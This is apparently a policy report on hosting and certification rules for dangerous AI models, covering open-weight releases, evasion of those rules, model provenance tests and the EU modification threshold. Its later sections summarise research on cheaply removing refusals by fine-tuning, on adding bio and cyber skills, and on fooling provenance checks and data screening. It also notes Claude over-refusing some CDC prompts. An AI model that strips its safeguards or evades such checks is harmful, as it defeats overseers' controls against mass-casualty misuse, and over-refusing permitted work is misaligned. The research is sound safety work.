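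**Contract.** If Anthropic had learned of a breach, it could have sued or refused to supply the next version. After the appeals ruling, a company that refuses risks a designation. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) calls the ruling "a troubling precedent for defense contractors". CCIA, the technology trade association that opposed the EU's cloud proposal, supported Anthropic in court, but its worry follows from the majority's reasoning, which doesn't distinguish a secret restriction from one the customer has read.

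**Model training.** Learned refusals are in the weights, so they work even on an isolated network, but they are imprecise. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix this. A model has only the information people give it, which may not show whether the names in a spreadsheet belong to Americans, or whether a list of targets will go to an officer or straight to a drone.

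Training was also the tool that most worried the government. Lawfare described the government's concern that Anthropic might build undisclosed restrictions into its products. Anthropic could address this by disclosing every restriction and letting the department test them, but the department would still object to having the restrictions at all.

Account controls would probably work better for weapons than for surveillance. A host could keep Claude disconnected from any software that can fire a weapon, and an inspector could check the connections. But an analyst who profiles Americans might use the same account and the same kinds of documents as a colleague who tracks foreign spies.

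The risk scores in Claude Gov's logs were a start, but someone independent would have had to review them. Secrecy alone didn't rule this out, since Anthropic had clearance for classified work. But the department would have had to agree, and it might not have wanted a supplier to see its operations. Reviewers could use logs to detect a surveillance program that runs for months, but they would see the record of a missile strike too late to prevent it.

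A filter between the users and the model could block requests. OpenAI reportedly agreed on a "safety layer" with the department, which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in an internal memo. He was criticizing a rival that had just announced a Pentagon deal, but any filter on the department's own machines has a weakness, because the department can switch it off. Attestation could show an outsider that the filter was running, if the department let the reports leave its network.

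If Anthropic had hosted Claude itself, it could have screened every request and closed accounts. But it could also have cut off the military in the middle of an operation, which Michael said he feared. Any host that can enforce limits on a customer can also cut off that customer's access, and a military has good reasons to avoid depending on such a host.

### When the customer is also the certifier

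The Defense Information Systems Agency approves IL6 hosts for the Defense Department, which it is part of. This works reasonably well for protecting secrets, because the department suffers if they leak. It would work much worse for use limits, which restrict the department itself. If a hosting rule required certified facilities to prevent certain military uses, the agency would have to report its own superiors, and its main penalty would be to withdraw approval from systems the department's own forces depend on.

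A certifier outside the department would need staff with security clearances and a legal right to enter. Congressional committees and the department's inspector general already oversee classified programs, so either could review the logs. But the inspector general works inside the department, and the committees depend heavily on what officials tell them.

These overseers would also need a rule to check against. Congress could write the two limits into law and define "mass surveillance" and "autonomous". A contract for "all lawful uses" would then exclude the prohibited uses, whichever company supplied the model, and the department could no longer object that a private company was deciding.

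## Open-weight models: running AI outside certified facilities

The Pentagon depended on Anthropic for each new version of Claude, which gave the company some influence over how the military used it. The developer of an open-weight model gives up most of this kind of influence, because people who have downloaded the weights can keep using them even if the developer changes its mind. A hosting requirement could still apply to everyone who runs the model, but the regulator would have to find them to enforce it.

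### The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026. For 12 days people could use it only through Moonshot's apps and API, so the company could still screen requests, close accounts or withdraw the model. On November 4 it posted the weights on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

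Publishing a model's weights is irreversible. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that users can remove an open model's safeguards, pass on copies and run them on private systems that nobody monitors. If Moonshot deleted its download page tomorrow, every copy already downloaded would still work.

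Other companies help an open model spread. Huawei announced that its AI systems could run K3.1 Pro, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), so a host doesn't need American chips. The earlier Kimi K3, from July, has a page on Dell's section of Hugging Face, and the hosting company Doubleword advertises it to customers. Hugging Face also has *Kimi K3* pages under other users' accounts, though these may describe the model without hosting its weights.

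Moonshot's license sets some conditions on the use of K3. In a statement carried by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (*Kimi K3开放日*), the company said anyone could use K3 for internal research or build it into products for end users, and referred people with other plans to the license. Moonshot could sue a business that broke the terms, but it would first have to learn about the breach, and the threat of a lawsuit would do little to deter a criminal group.

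People also publish compressed versions of open models. The usual method, quantization, stores each weight with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the model to a quarter of its size. Each weight can then take only 16 values instead of 65,536, so the model is usually somewhat less accurate, as the compressed Llama model was in the *Attestable Audits* experiment. Some developers now release their models already compressed. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 comes with 4-bit weights, according to All Things How's *Kimi K2.6*.

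### Hardware for one user and for millions

Kimi K2.6 has a trillion weights. At 4 bits each, they take up

10^12 × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 500 gigabytes.

A server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs has 640 gigabytes of memory, which leaves 140 for working data, such as the text of conversations in progress. Kimi K3.1 Pro is almost three times as large and would need three such servers at the same compression. Google's Gemma 4 31B, an open model from April 2026, is small enough to fit on a single gaming GPU.

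Rental prices vary a lot between providers. The last column assumes $3 an hour for each 80-gigabyte GPU.

| Model | Weights | Memory at 4 bits | Hardware | Assumed rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 15.5 GB | One GPU with 24 GB or more | $3 or less |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 500 GB | Eight 80 GB GPUs | $24 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 24 such GPUs | $72 |

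A gaming GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory costs from about one thousand to a few thousand dollars, while a new server with eight data center GPUs costs several hundred thousand. A $300,000 server would have to run for 12,500 hours, or about 17 months without a break, before buying it became cheaper than renting one at $24 an hour, even ignoring electricity and repairs. Anyone who needs the model for only a few weeks will therefore rent.

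A patient user can manage with less. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that it uses only some of its weights, about 104 billion, to produce each token. At 4 bits these take up 52 gigabytes. A workstation with enough ordinary memory to hold the whole model, and able to read 250 gigabytes a second, could produce at most about five tokens a second:

250 ÷ 52 ≈ 5.

This would be too slow for a commercial chat service but perfectly usable for someone with a dozen questions about viruses.

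A large public service is much harder to hide than a single user with 24 rented GPUs, who looks like thousands of other cloud customers. If five million people each received 10,000 tokens a day from K3.1 Pro, the service would have to produce an average of about 580,000 tokens a second. If a group of three servers can produce 10,000 tokens a second across many users, the service would need 58 groups, or about 1,400 GPUs, and more at busy times. It would also need staff, advertising, a way to take payments and a lot of electricity, so a regulator could find it quickly.

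### How far open models trail closed ones

The best open models are weaker than the best closed ones, so a government worried about a new capability has some time before anyone can download a model that has it. Researchers usually measure this gap by how long an open model takes to match a score that a closed model has already reached.

Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) gives the newest estimate. The research group Epoch AI has measured both general and cyber capabilities, while AISI has measured only cyber capabilities. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, reported its own figure in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*.

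| Source | Capability | Open model | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon's Ergo | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, summer 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General | The best available each day | 4 months on average |
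| NIST, spring 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |

These numbers depend heavily on method. For its general estimate, Epoch AI took the best open model available on each day and found the latest date when the leading closed model was not clearly better. It treated the two as level if the open model won at least 5% of comparisons on randomly resampled test results. This standard is generous, and the average delay would grow from four months to six if the open model had to have the higher estimated score.

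Open models also do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers optimize more aggressively for the public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, found that open models trailed closed ones by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. In October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its Intelligence Index so that 60% of it relied on private questions or unpublished answers, and the best closed model's lead over the best open one grew from 3 points to 12. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 on the new index, down from 55 on the old one a few days earlier.

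Epoch AI adds that closed developers sometimes withhold their strongest models, so the real frontier may be further ahead of open models than these comparisons suggest. Those withheld models matter less to a regulator who wants to know when the public will be able to download models as capable as the ones customers can already use.

AISI tested the models' cyber skills on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on attacks against simulated company networks. One of these attacks had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. The networks had no active defenders, so the results are better evidence of how the models rank than of what any of them could do to a well-protected company. AISI also made no special effort to draw out the open models' full abilities,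 which probably made them look slightly weaker than they are.

An open model can improve quickly without getting larger. In July, British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top US models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The testers had switched off the US models' outer safeguards to measure their maximum capability, so ordinary customers would have seen a smaller difference. By October, Moonshot had trained K3 further to make K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the model's score rose from 58% to 95% on one independent cyber test and from 41% to 64% on a broader cyber index. These tests differ from the government's,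 so they don't show that K3.1 Pro has caught up with the US models, but the reassuring July result was a poor guide to what Moonshot's model could do three months later.

None of this measures virology, and AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other capabilities. The only relevant finding is from NIST, which found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the US models it used for comparison.

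Consumer hardware takes longer to catch up because the leading open models no longer fit on it. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a gaming GPU matched the frontier within a year. That estimate predates the models in the table above, and overall scores can hide differences between skills. A small model has less room to store facts, so detailed knowledge of pathogens might take longer to reach a home computer than coding skill. A user could partly compensate by giving the model scientific papers. One commenter on the LessWrong analysis, who had access to Claude Opus 4.6, sometimes chose an open model with 27 billion weights for programming instead, but found that it needed close supervision.

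A hosting requirement based on computation could miss these models altogether. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train Kimi K2.5, which is below even the EU's threshold of 10^25. For Kimi K3, the formula in the expired US export rule gives a rough idea if we count only the 104 billion weights active at a time:

10^26 ÷ (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 160 trillion tokens.

Moonshot would have had to train K3 on about 160 trillion tokens to reach the usual US threshold. The estimate for K2.5, which uses 32 billion weights at a time, implies that it was trained on about 30 trillion tokens. The same amount of text would put K3 near 2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold. Later training adds to the total, but probably not the fivefold increase needed to reach the US threshold. The export rule would have exempted K3 anyway, because Moonshot published the weights.

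### Who could evade the requirement

Suppose a successor to Kimi K3.1 Pro is as good at virology as the closed model in the earlier examples. By the time anyone notices, people have downloaded it thousands of times. The government then passes a law requiring anyone who runs it to use a certified facility.

A hospital that uses the model to summarize patients' records would find it hard to break this law unnoticed. It has purchase records, an IT department, a technology budget and hundreds of employees who might complain. Health inspectors can already visit, and the hospital could lose its license, insurance or public funding. It would almost certainly comply, either by certifying its own server room or by moving to a certified host. A doctor could still run a small model on a laptop without telling anyone, and hospitals already struggle to prevent this with other software.

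Commercial hosts have to advertise, so an inspector could find them with a search engine, open an account and ask for the model by name. The regulator could fine an uncertified host or order it to stop. For open models, the requirement would probably do the most good at these commercial hosts. A certified host could check accounts and screen requests even though the developer no longer can, and most people would rather pay a host than maintain 24 GPUs. Moonshot charges $10 for a million tokens of K3.1 Pro's output, which is less than it costs to rent the hardware in the table for ten minutes. Screening at the large hosts would stop some careless or impulsive misuse. It would not stop a customer who rents bare servers and installs the model herself, because the provider normally can't see what she is running.

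Foreign hosts are harder to regulate. If an American sends questions to a data center in a country without a certification requirement, US inspectors have no right to enter it. The US government could forbid American companies to buy the service, or make banks refuse the payments, and large companies would obey. An individual could get around both measures with a foreign account and a VPN, which hides where an internet connection comes from. A strict domestic rule might send more customers to foreign hosts if certified hosts charged more to cover the cost of certification.

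Running a small model at home uses no more electricity than playing a video game, and the computer doesn't need the internet after the download. The police could discover the model only by searching the computer. They might do that while investigating something else, and prosecutors could then add a charge for running the model. But a law that made offenders of many harmless hobbyists, and caught only the few whose computers the police happened to search, would be unfair and probably unpopular.

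Criminal groups have the most reason to evade the law and the money to do it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarizes an October 2026 experiment that used GLM-5.3 to turn public Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases. Each attack cost about $1,000 to develop and needed only one click from the victim. The cost of renting a few GPUs would not deter a group that could earn far more than that from an attack, and the group could also pay with a stolen card or use hacked machines.

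An additional fine would not deter people already planning extortion or murder. The law could still help the police, who might find the model and a list of pathogens before they could prove a plot. If running the model outside a certified facility were an offense, they could make an arrest earlier, provided something else had led them to the group.

The impostor with the invented biotech firm doesn't need to deceive anyone to use an open-weight model, because nobody asks who she is.

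### Duties for repositories, cloud companies and chip sellers

Since the regulator can't easily find every user, it might put duties on the companies they depend on.

**Model repositories** such as Hugging Face could be required to withhold a dangerous model until someone had tested it, and to remove it if a regulator ordered them to. New York's licensing bill already treats a platform that hosts a high-risk system's public code as its operator. Testing before publication is practical when developers offer access in stages. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported on July 16 that people could use Kimi K3 online but Moonshot would not release the weights until July 27. The British and American testers published their first results on July 23, four days before the planned release. If they had found something alarming, a repository legally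 required to wait could have refused to publish the files.

Removing a model after its release works much less well. A repository can recognize an exact copy by its hash, but not a copy with even one altered weight. Users can also move to a foreign site or share the files directly. A duty on repositories is therefore most useful before the first release, and even then only if the developer doesn't choose a repository in another country.

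**Cloud companies** could be required to check customers' identities and report large rentals. Renting 24 GPUs for a week would cost about $12,000 at the assumed price, and many startups and university groups spend that much. A provider that reported every such customer would overwhelm the regulator with the names of harmless customers. Heim and colleagues found that providers can easily close an account after a complaint or a police request, but someone would have to notice the misuse first.

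**Chip sellers** could be required to keep records of buyers. The November 2026 US rule on remote access starts at the equivalent of about 760 H100s. It could affect the service with five million users if its operator were based in China, but not a group with 24 GPUs. A threshold low enough to include that group would also cover a great many ordinary businesses. Shops sell gaming GPUs to anyone, used data center chips are resold privately, and American rules have little effect on Huawei's customers in China.

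Chip controls may slow the developers of open models more than the people who run them. EconoTimes reported in late November that US limits on advanced computing could delay the next models from Moonshot and Z.ai, and that Z.ai's GLM-5.5 might slip into 2027.

### Leaked weights

A closed model can also become publicly available through a leak, as Meta's LLaMA did in 2023. Meta asked websites to take down copies, but people kept sharing them, and programmers soon got the smaller versions running on laptops. That July, Meta openly released the next version, Llama 2.

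A later leak involved the French company Mistral. In January 2024 an unfamiliar model called Miqu appeared on Hugging Face, and users noticed that it answered much like Mistral's models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed version of an older Mistral model. Encrypted delivery protects against this kind of leak, which the vaccine institute in the earlier example could cause if its developer sent it ordinary files.

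Neither leak involved the most capable model of its time or led to a known disaster, but both show how little a company can do after its weights leak. Under a hosting requirement, authorities could punish the person who leaked the files and any business that offered the model without permission. Respectable hosts would avoid stolen weights even without the requirement, since the developer could sue them. Fewer people will therefore build products on a leaked model than on a published one, which makes a leak somewhat less harmful, but anyone who wants the weights for a crime can get them either way.

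### The debate over publication

Supporters of open models point to benefits that a certified host can't fully provide. AISI says organizations can keep their data on their own machines, adapt a model to a particular task, and rely on it without fear that the developer will change or withdraw it. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, also requires the weights. A hospital in France could use an open model without worrying about US warrants, and a government agency could keep working if a foreign supplier cut off its service.

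Open-weight models also bring competition. On cyber tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2. In another comparison, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 as capable of many of the coding tasks that drove Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. Axios quoted the argument that American AI companies would not lobby Washington against open models unless they saw them as serious competitors. That is a good reason to examine the companies' warnings carefully, though self-interested warnings can still be correct.

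Open models can help defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during an incident that The Next Web calls "OpenAI's breach" (*Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI finds this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He says a hospital can't change its methods in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

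Papadatos thinks the industry should not publish dangerous capabilities at all. The main argument for withholding them is that publication can't be undone. If a closed model proves more dangerous than expected, its developer can add a filter or close the service the same day. The developer of an open model can't do either for copies that people have already downloaded. People harmed by a weapon built with a published model would also have had no say in the decision to publish it, whereas a hospital that has to rent a slightly worse or more expensive model loses some money and convenience.

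The benefit of withholding a model's weights depends on what else is available. If three comparable models are already on Hugging Face, withholding a fourth does little for safety. Withholding matters most for the first model with a new dangerous ability, but that model's developer may be in a country that doesn't restrict publication. If one company withholds its model and a competitor publishes an equivalent six months later, the first company has delayed public access to that ability by six months.

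AISI regards such a delay as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools. In cybersecurity, a few months is enough to repair a lot of software, although some hospitals and factories will still be running old versions. The delay is much less useful in biology, because developing, testing and distributing a vaccine usually takes longer than the whole gap between closed and open models, and nobody can prepare vaccines for every pathogen that someone might design. The case for withholding is therefore strongest for models like the virology model, but a short delay is also least adequate for them, and governments would need an agreement that included China.

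For most models, the case for publication seems stronger. Running Gemma on a gaming computer gives the owner privacy and independence at very little risk to anyone else, and a rule that required running it in a certified data center would take both away. Restrictions make more sense if they apply only when tests show that a model would give serious help with mass-casualty weapons beyond what people can already download. Few governments can currently make that judgment before a model is released. The White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models don't cover open ones so far, according to The Next Web.

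Some developers may be working on their own rules. EconoTimes describes a document attributed to DeepSeek that sorts releases into three tiers by comparing each new model with the strongest open model and with the worldwide frontier. One tier allows publication of the weights under certain conditions. This comparison accounts for what people can already download, but it has the same weakness as the moving threshold in the expired US export rule. Each publication raises the level that counts as already available, so a series of small steps could end with a model that nobody would have agreed to publish at the start.

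## Fine-tuned and distilled models: which versions a rule covers

Small changes also complicate the regulation of closed-weight models, because developers and customers keep modifying them after approval. Suppose a regulator has certified the virology model and the data center that runs it. The vaccine institute then has the model fine-tuned on ten years of its laboratory notes to adapt it to the institute's abbreviations and equipment. The new version answers the institute's questions better, but it may also refuse fewer dangerous requests.

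No hosting requirement for dangerous models is in force, so no law determines whether a fine-tuned or distilled version still counts as the certified model. A regulator would have to decide both whether the new version must stay in a certified facility and whether the host may offer it under the old approval, and the answers can differ.

### Fingerprints and descendants

The simplest rule identifies the certified model by the hash of its weights. Any edit to the weights changes the hash, so the institute's version and a compressed copy would both count as new models.

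This strictness makes sense for approval, since nobody has tested the new version, but it would create a serious loophole in custody because anyone could exempt the model from the rule by changing one number.

A rule could instead cover the certified model and all its descendants, meaning every model made by modifying its weights or a descendant's weights. The institute's version would then have to stay in a certified facility, however little the institute had changed it. The rule would also cover harmless descendants, such as a version cut down so that it can only sort the institute's mail, unless the regulator exempted models that passed a test.

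The two rules work best together. Every descendant stays in certified facilities by default, and the host needs approval for each version it offers, perhaps after a quick automated test. Inside a certified service, the host's own records show which model each version came from. Ancestry is harder to establish when an inspector finds an unfamiliar model somewhere else and its operator claims to have trained it from scratch.

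### Evidence of ancestry

The operator's documents may not show whether the rule covers a model. *TokenPrint* (2026), a study of model ancestry, points out that the published description of an open-weight model may not say which model its developer started from.

An inspector who can copy the weights has the best evidence of a model's origins. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods that reconstruct a family tree of models from weights alone, and statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently. It also describes watermarks, which are hidden marks that a developer plants in advance. Users can disable marks that depend on the text-generation software. Marks in the weights are harder to remove, but designers struggle to make them both durable and unnoticeable.

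The inspector can often only send questions to a service and study the answers. *Witness Overlap* (2026) reports error rates for a test that works this way, using 176 language models. The test found 146 of 160 true descendants, or 91%, and wrongly matched one of 2,400 unrelated pairs.

Those numbers look excellent, but they would produce many false accusations in a large search. Suppose a regulator screens 100,000 models and 50 of them descend from the virology model. The test would find about 46 of the 50. It would also wrongly flag about

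100,000 ÷ 2,400 ≈ 42

unrelated models, so nearly half of the flagged models would be innocent. The true rate of false matches could also be quite different, since a single error is too few to measure it well.

Newer methods try to guarantee a limit on such errors. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) criticizes earlier methods for lacking this guarantee and for naming only one parent, even though a model can be merged from several others. Its method lists likely relatives instead. In a test with two true relatives among 50 candidates, the lists achieved 96% coverage of the true relatives and averaged 2.1 models.

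*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tests whether one model descends from another by using the order of the original model's training data. Later examples partly overwrite the traces of earlier ones. Developers shuffle the data at random, so an unrelated model should not show the same pattern. If a service's answers fit the training order of a virology model, the service's model probably descends from it. The method mathematically controls the rate of false accusations, but it needs the developer's record of the order, which a regulator could require developers to keep.

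Tracing a model to its source is harder if the operator tries to hide the connection. *Stemma* (2026) proposes another test based on a model's answers, but it assumes that nobody has altered the model or its interface to evade the test, which a thief would have every reason to do. *TokenPrint* also cautions that outputs can't reliably establish a model's exact ancestry. A match should therefore justify a demand to see the weights, which would be better evidence for a penalty.

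### The European one-third threshold

In the European Union, the company that puts a general-purpose model on the market is its "provider" and has legal duties. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

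A customer often doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it. In that case, the European Commission (2025) uses a third of a legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the original model is in the most capable category and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models.

The new provider's duties normally cover only the modification. But if the original model is in the most capable category, the modified one is too, and its provider must notify the Commission and meet the additional duties for that category. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

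The threshold applies only when someone other than the original developer modifies the model. As the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains, further training by the original developer never creates a new model, however much computation it uses. That makes sense for assigning duties, since the developer already has them. If a hosting rule worked the same way, a developer could transform a certified model without new approval.

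The guidelines don't restrict where anyone may run a model, but a hosting rule could borrow the one-third threshold. An experiment described in O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, shows how much the threshold would miss. They trained models on 550 billion tokens, then fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens of biology text to see whether their safeguards would survive. The model's size was the same in both stages, so we can compare the computation by comparing the tokens:

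305 million ÷ 550 billion ≈ 0.06%.

The researchers used 305 million tokens, and the one-third threshold would be about 600 times that, or 183 billion. Yet safeguards they had added after the main training failed with less than a tenth of the 305 million.

The gap is larger for frontier models, because developers train them on more text. A model with a trillion weights, trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, would have processed about 33 trillion tokens. Someone could fine-tune it on another 11 trillion tokens, about 36,000 times as many as in the experiment, before reaching the threshold. The 25% allowance in the expired US export rule had nearly the same weakness.

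The Commission's underlying test, whether a modification significantly changes a model's systemic risk, is better than its one-third compute threshold. A customer who strips out a model's safeguards might meet that test however little computation the change uses. The Commission also cites general EU product guidance, under which a product may count as new after important changes meant to alter its "original performance, purpose or type". A regulator could argue that removing refusals fits this description. But the customer could point to the one-third threshold, which the Commission expected few modifications to exceed at first.

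| Test for a new version | Result for the institute's fine-tuned model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Does it have the same hash? | New model | A trivial edit is enough to escape a custody rule |
| Does it descend from the certified model? | Still covered | Needs evidence and includes harmless versions |
| Did the change take over a third of the original computation? | Same model | Misses cheap but dangerous changes |
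| Are its abilities or risks significantly different? | Depends on test results | Somebody has to test every version |

Senator Warner's bill avoids part of the problem by covering models that "could be modified to exhibit" dangerous abilities. The regulator would then consider likely modifications before approving the original model, so it would need to know what fine-tuning can do.

### Removing safeguards

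Researchers have known since at least 2023 that fine-tuning can cheaply undo a model's learned refusals. Casper and colleagues cite many studies in which safeguards failed within dozens of steps (small adjustments of the weights) of hostile fine-tuning. Several of those studies used developers' own fine-tuning services, so keeping the weights in a data center was not enough to protect the safeguards.

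Since then, developers of defenses have often reported that their models resist thousands of hostile examples. But according to Casper and colleagues, when outside teams attack the same kinds of defenses, even the best last only several hundred fine-tuning steps. They add that a defense that lasted thousands of steps might still be weak, because that much fine-tuning may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

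Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) compared 21 open-weight models under nine kinds of tampering in *TamperBench*. They tried up to 40 settings for each combination of model and tampering method, and scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more compliant, specific and convincing answers. They counted only results in which the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a general knowledge test, because a model that has lost its general abilities is of little use to an attacker.

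Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of tampering. Five of the models had special defenses, including one called TAR that lowered the worst score by 0.12. But TAR also cut the model's accuracy on the knowledge test from about 45% to 18%, a loss few customers would accept. Part of the drop occurred because the model stopped following the answer format.

Most of these models had 8 billion weights or fewer. In a smaller experiment, 64 harmful examples were enough to bring the score of a model with 32 billion weights to 0.86 and that of one with 70 billion to 0.93. Size alone doesn't seem to protect a model, though both are far smaller than frontier models. The scores also measure how readily a model answers, so a model with a high score may still give bad advice about viruses.

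Customers can remove safeguards by accident. Hossain and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data also made models more likely to answer harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a model on ordinary encyclopedia text and found that circuit breaking, a defense that disrupts the model's processing of dangerous material, quickly failed. The vaccine institute could unknowingly weaken the virology model's safeguards by fine-tuning the model on its own laboratory notes.

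### Adding dangerous skills

Removing a model's refusals reveals what it already knows, but a more ambitious attacker would also try to teach it new skills. OpenAI tested such an attack before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to 0% without harming its general abilities. They then trained it further in biology and in cyberattacks, and did not release the resulting models.

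The biology version improved substantially on many tests, partly because it had stopped refusing and partly because it had become more capable. It still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, on most of OpenAI's biology tests, but about the same on a set of outside tests. The cyber version barely improved and couldn't complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

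OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety group concluded that neither version reached its "High" level of risk. OpenAI was judging its own product, which it wanted to release. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that their training data were limited and their tools simple, so a better attacker might have gone further. The result applies to one model from 2025, and extra training would start from a much higher level with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

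Even this well-funded attacker could stay below the European threshold. Renting H100s at $3 an hour to perform 3.3 × 10^24 operations would cost about $13 million, based on Heim and colleagues' estimate of the chip's performance. An attacker who spent $9 million modifying a model in the most capable category would therefore not become the provider of a new model under the one-third criterion.

O'Brien and colleagues tried to make dangerous skills harder to add by keeping the knowledge out of the model from the start. They used keywords to find biology documents that might be relevant to weapons, and in some versions a second program checked the flagged documents. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. They then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each, some on the filtered text and one on all of it.

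The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge but much worse on biology questions related to weapons. They also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the 305 million tokens of biology text, more than ten times as much as the best earlier defenses withstood. That is still not much fine-tuning, since each attack took only about 17 hours on two data center GPUs. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data may be the real obstacle for attackers. The harmless substitute dataset they used, together with its test questions, cost its makers over $200,000.

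This defense has a large gap, because a filtered model could still answer a question if someone gave it a scientific paper containing the answer. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no tested defense resisted fine-tuning combined with supplied documents. The models were also small, and the tests used multiple-choice questions about facts, which are much easier than laboratory work.

How much data a developer filters out seems to matter. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data for gpt-oss, yet Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well in biology as a similar OpenAI model without that reduction. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, removed every document their filter caught.

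Filtering virology out of a model's training data would make the model useless to the vaccine institute. But O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could keep sensitive knowledge in a separate database and give a filtered model access to it only when the model is serving trusted users. A regulator could then apply the strictest hosting rules to the database and let the general model run in ordinary data centers.

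### Fine-tuning inside a certified service

So far, the attacker has had a copy of the weights. If the institute instead uploads its notes to the developer's certified service, the developer does the fine-tuning and keeps the new weights. The European Commission considers control of the weights an important factor in deciding who has modified a model, so the developer might remain responsible for the new version under EU law.

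The host can intervene at several points:

| Stage | Hosted fine-tuning | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Screen the data and check who the customer is | Nobody checks |
| During training | Limit the number of steps and mix in examples of refusals | The user controls the training |
| After training | Test the new version and repair its safeguards | The user can skip both |
| In use | Filter requests, keep records and withdraw the model | Nobody can withdraw it |

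Hossain and colleagues point out that defenses applied during or after fine-tuning need someone to control the process centrally, so they are mainly useful to companies that offer models as a service.

Their results also suggest that limits on hosted training could help. The researchers repeated some attacks with at most 64 steps and made only 2% of the training data harmful, roughly what a customer might get past a host that restricts training and screens most of the data. One defense tuned for this weaker attack reduced the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only to 0.41 on another. None of the defenses tuned this way did much against the full attack.

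Screening the data can miss harmful examples. Casper and colleagues list detecting disguised harmful data as an unsolved problem, and Hossain and colleagues cite attacks that pass a service's data checks. The impostor with the invented biotech firm could upload examples that all look like ordinary vaccine research. The host should therefore also test the finished version, for example by repeating the questions the original model had to refuse. If the new version answers many more of them, the host can keep it offline while investigating.

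A certification standard could make this test compulsory for every fine-tuned version. Most of the test can be automated, so it would cost little compared with a full approval. If the institute objected to the developer reading its unpublished notes, the screening software could run in a trusted execution environment (TEE). The regulator would also need to check that the host didn't choose easy questions, since a strict test would delay paying customers.

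The main advantage of hosted fine-tuning is that the host can permanently delete a bad version. The service loses this advantage if it lets customers download the fine-tuned model. Under a rule that covers descendants, the institute could download its version only to another certified facility.

### Distillation without the weights

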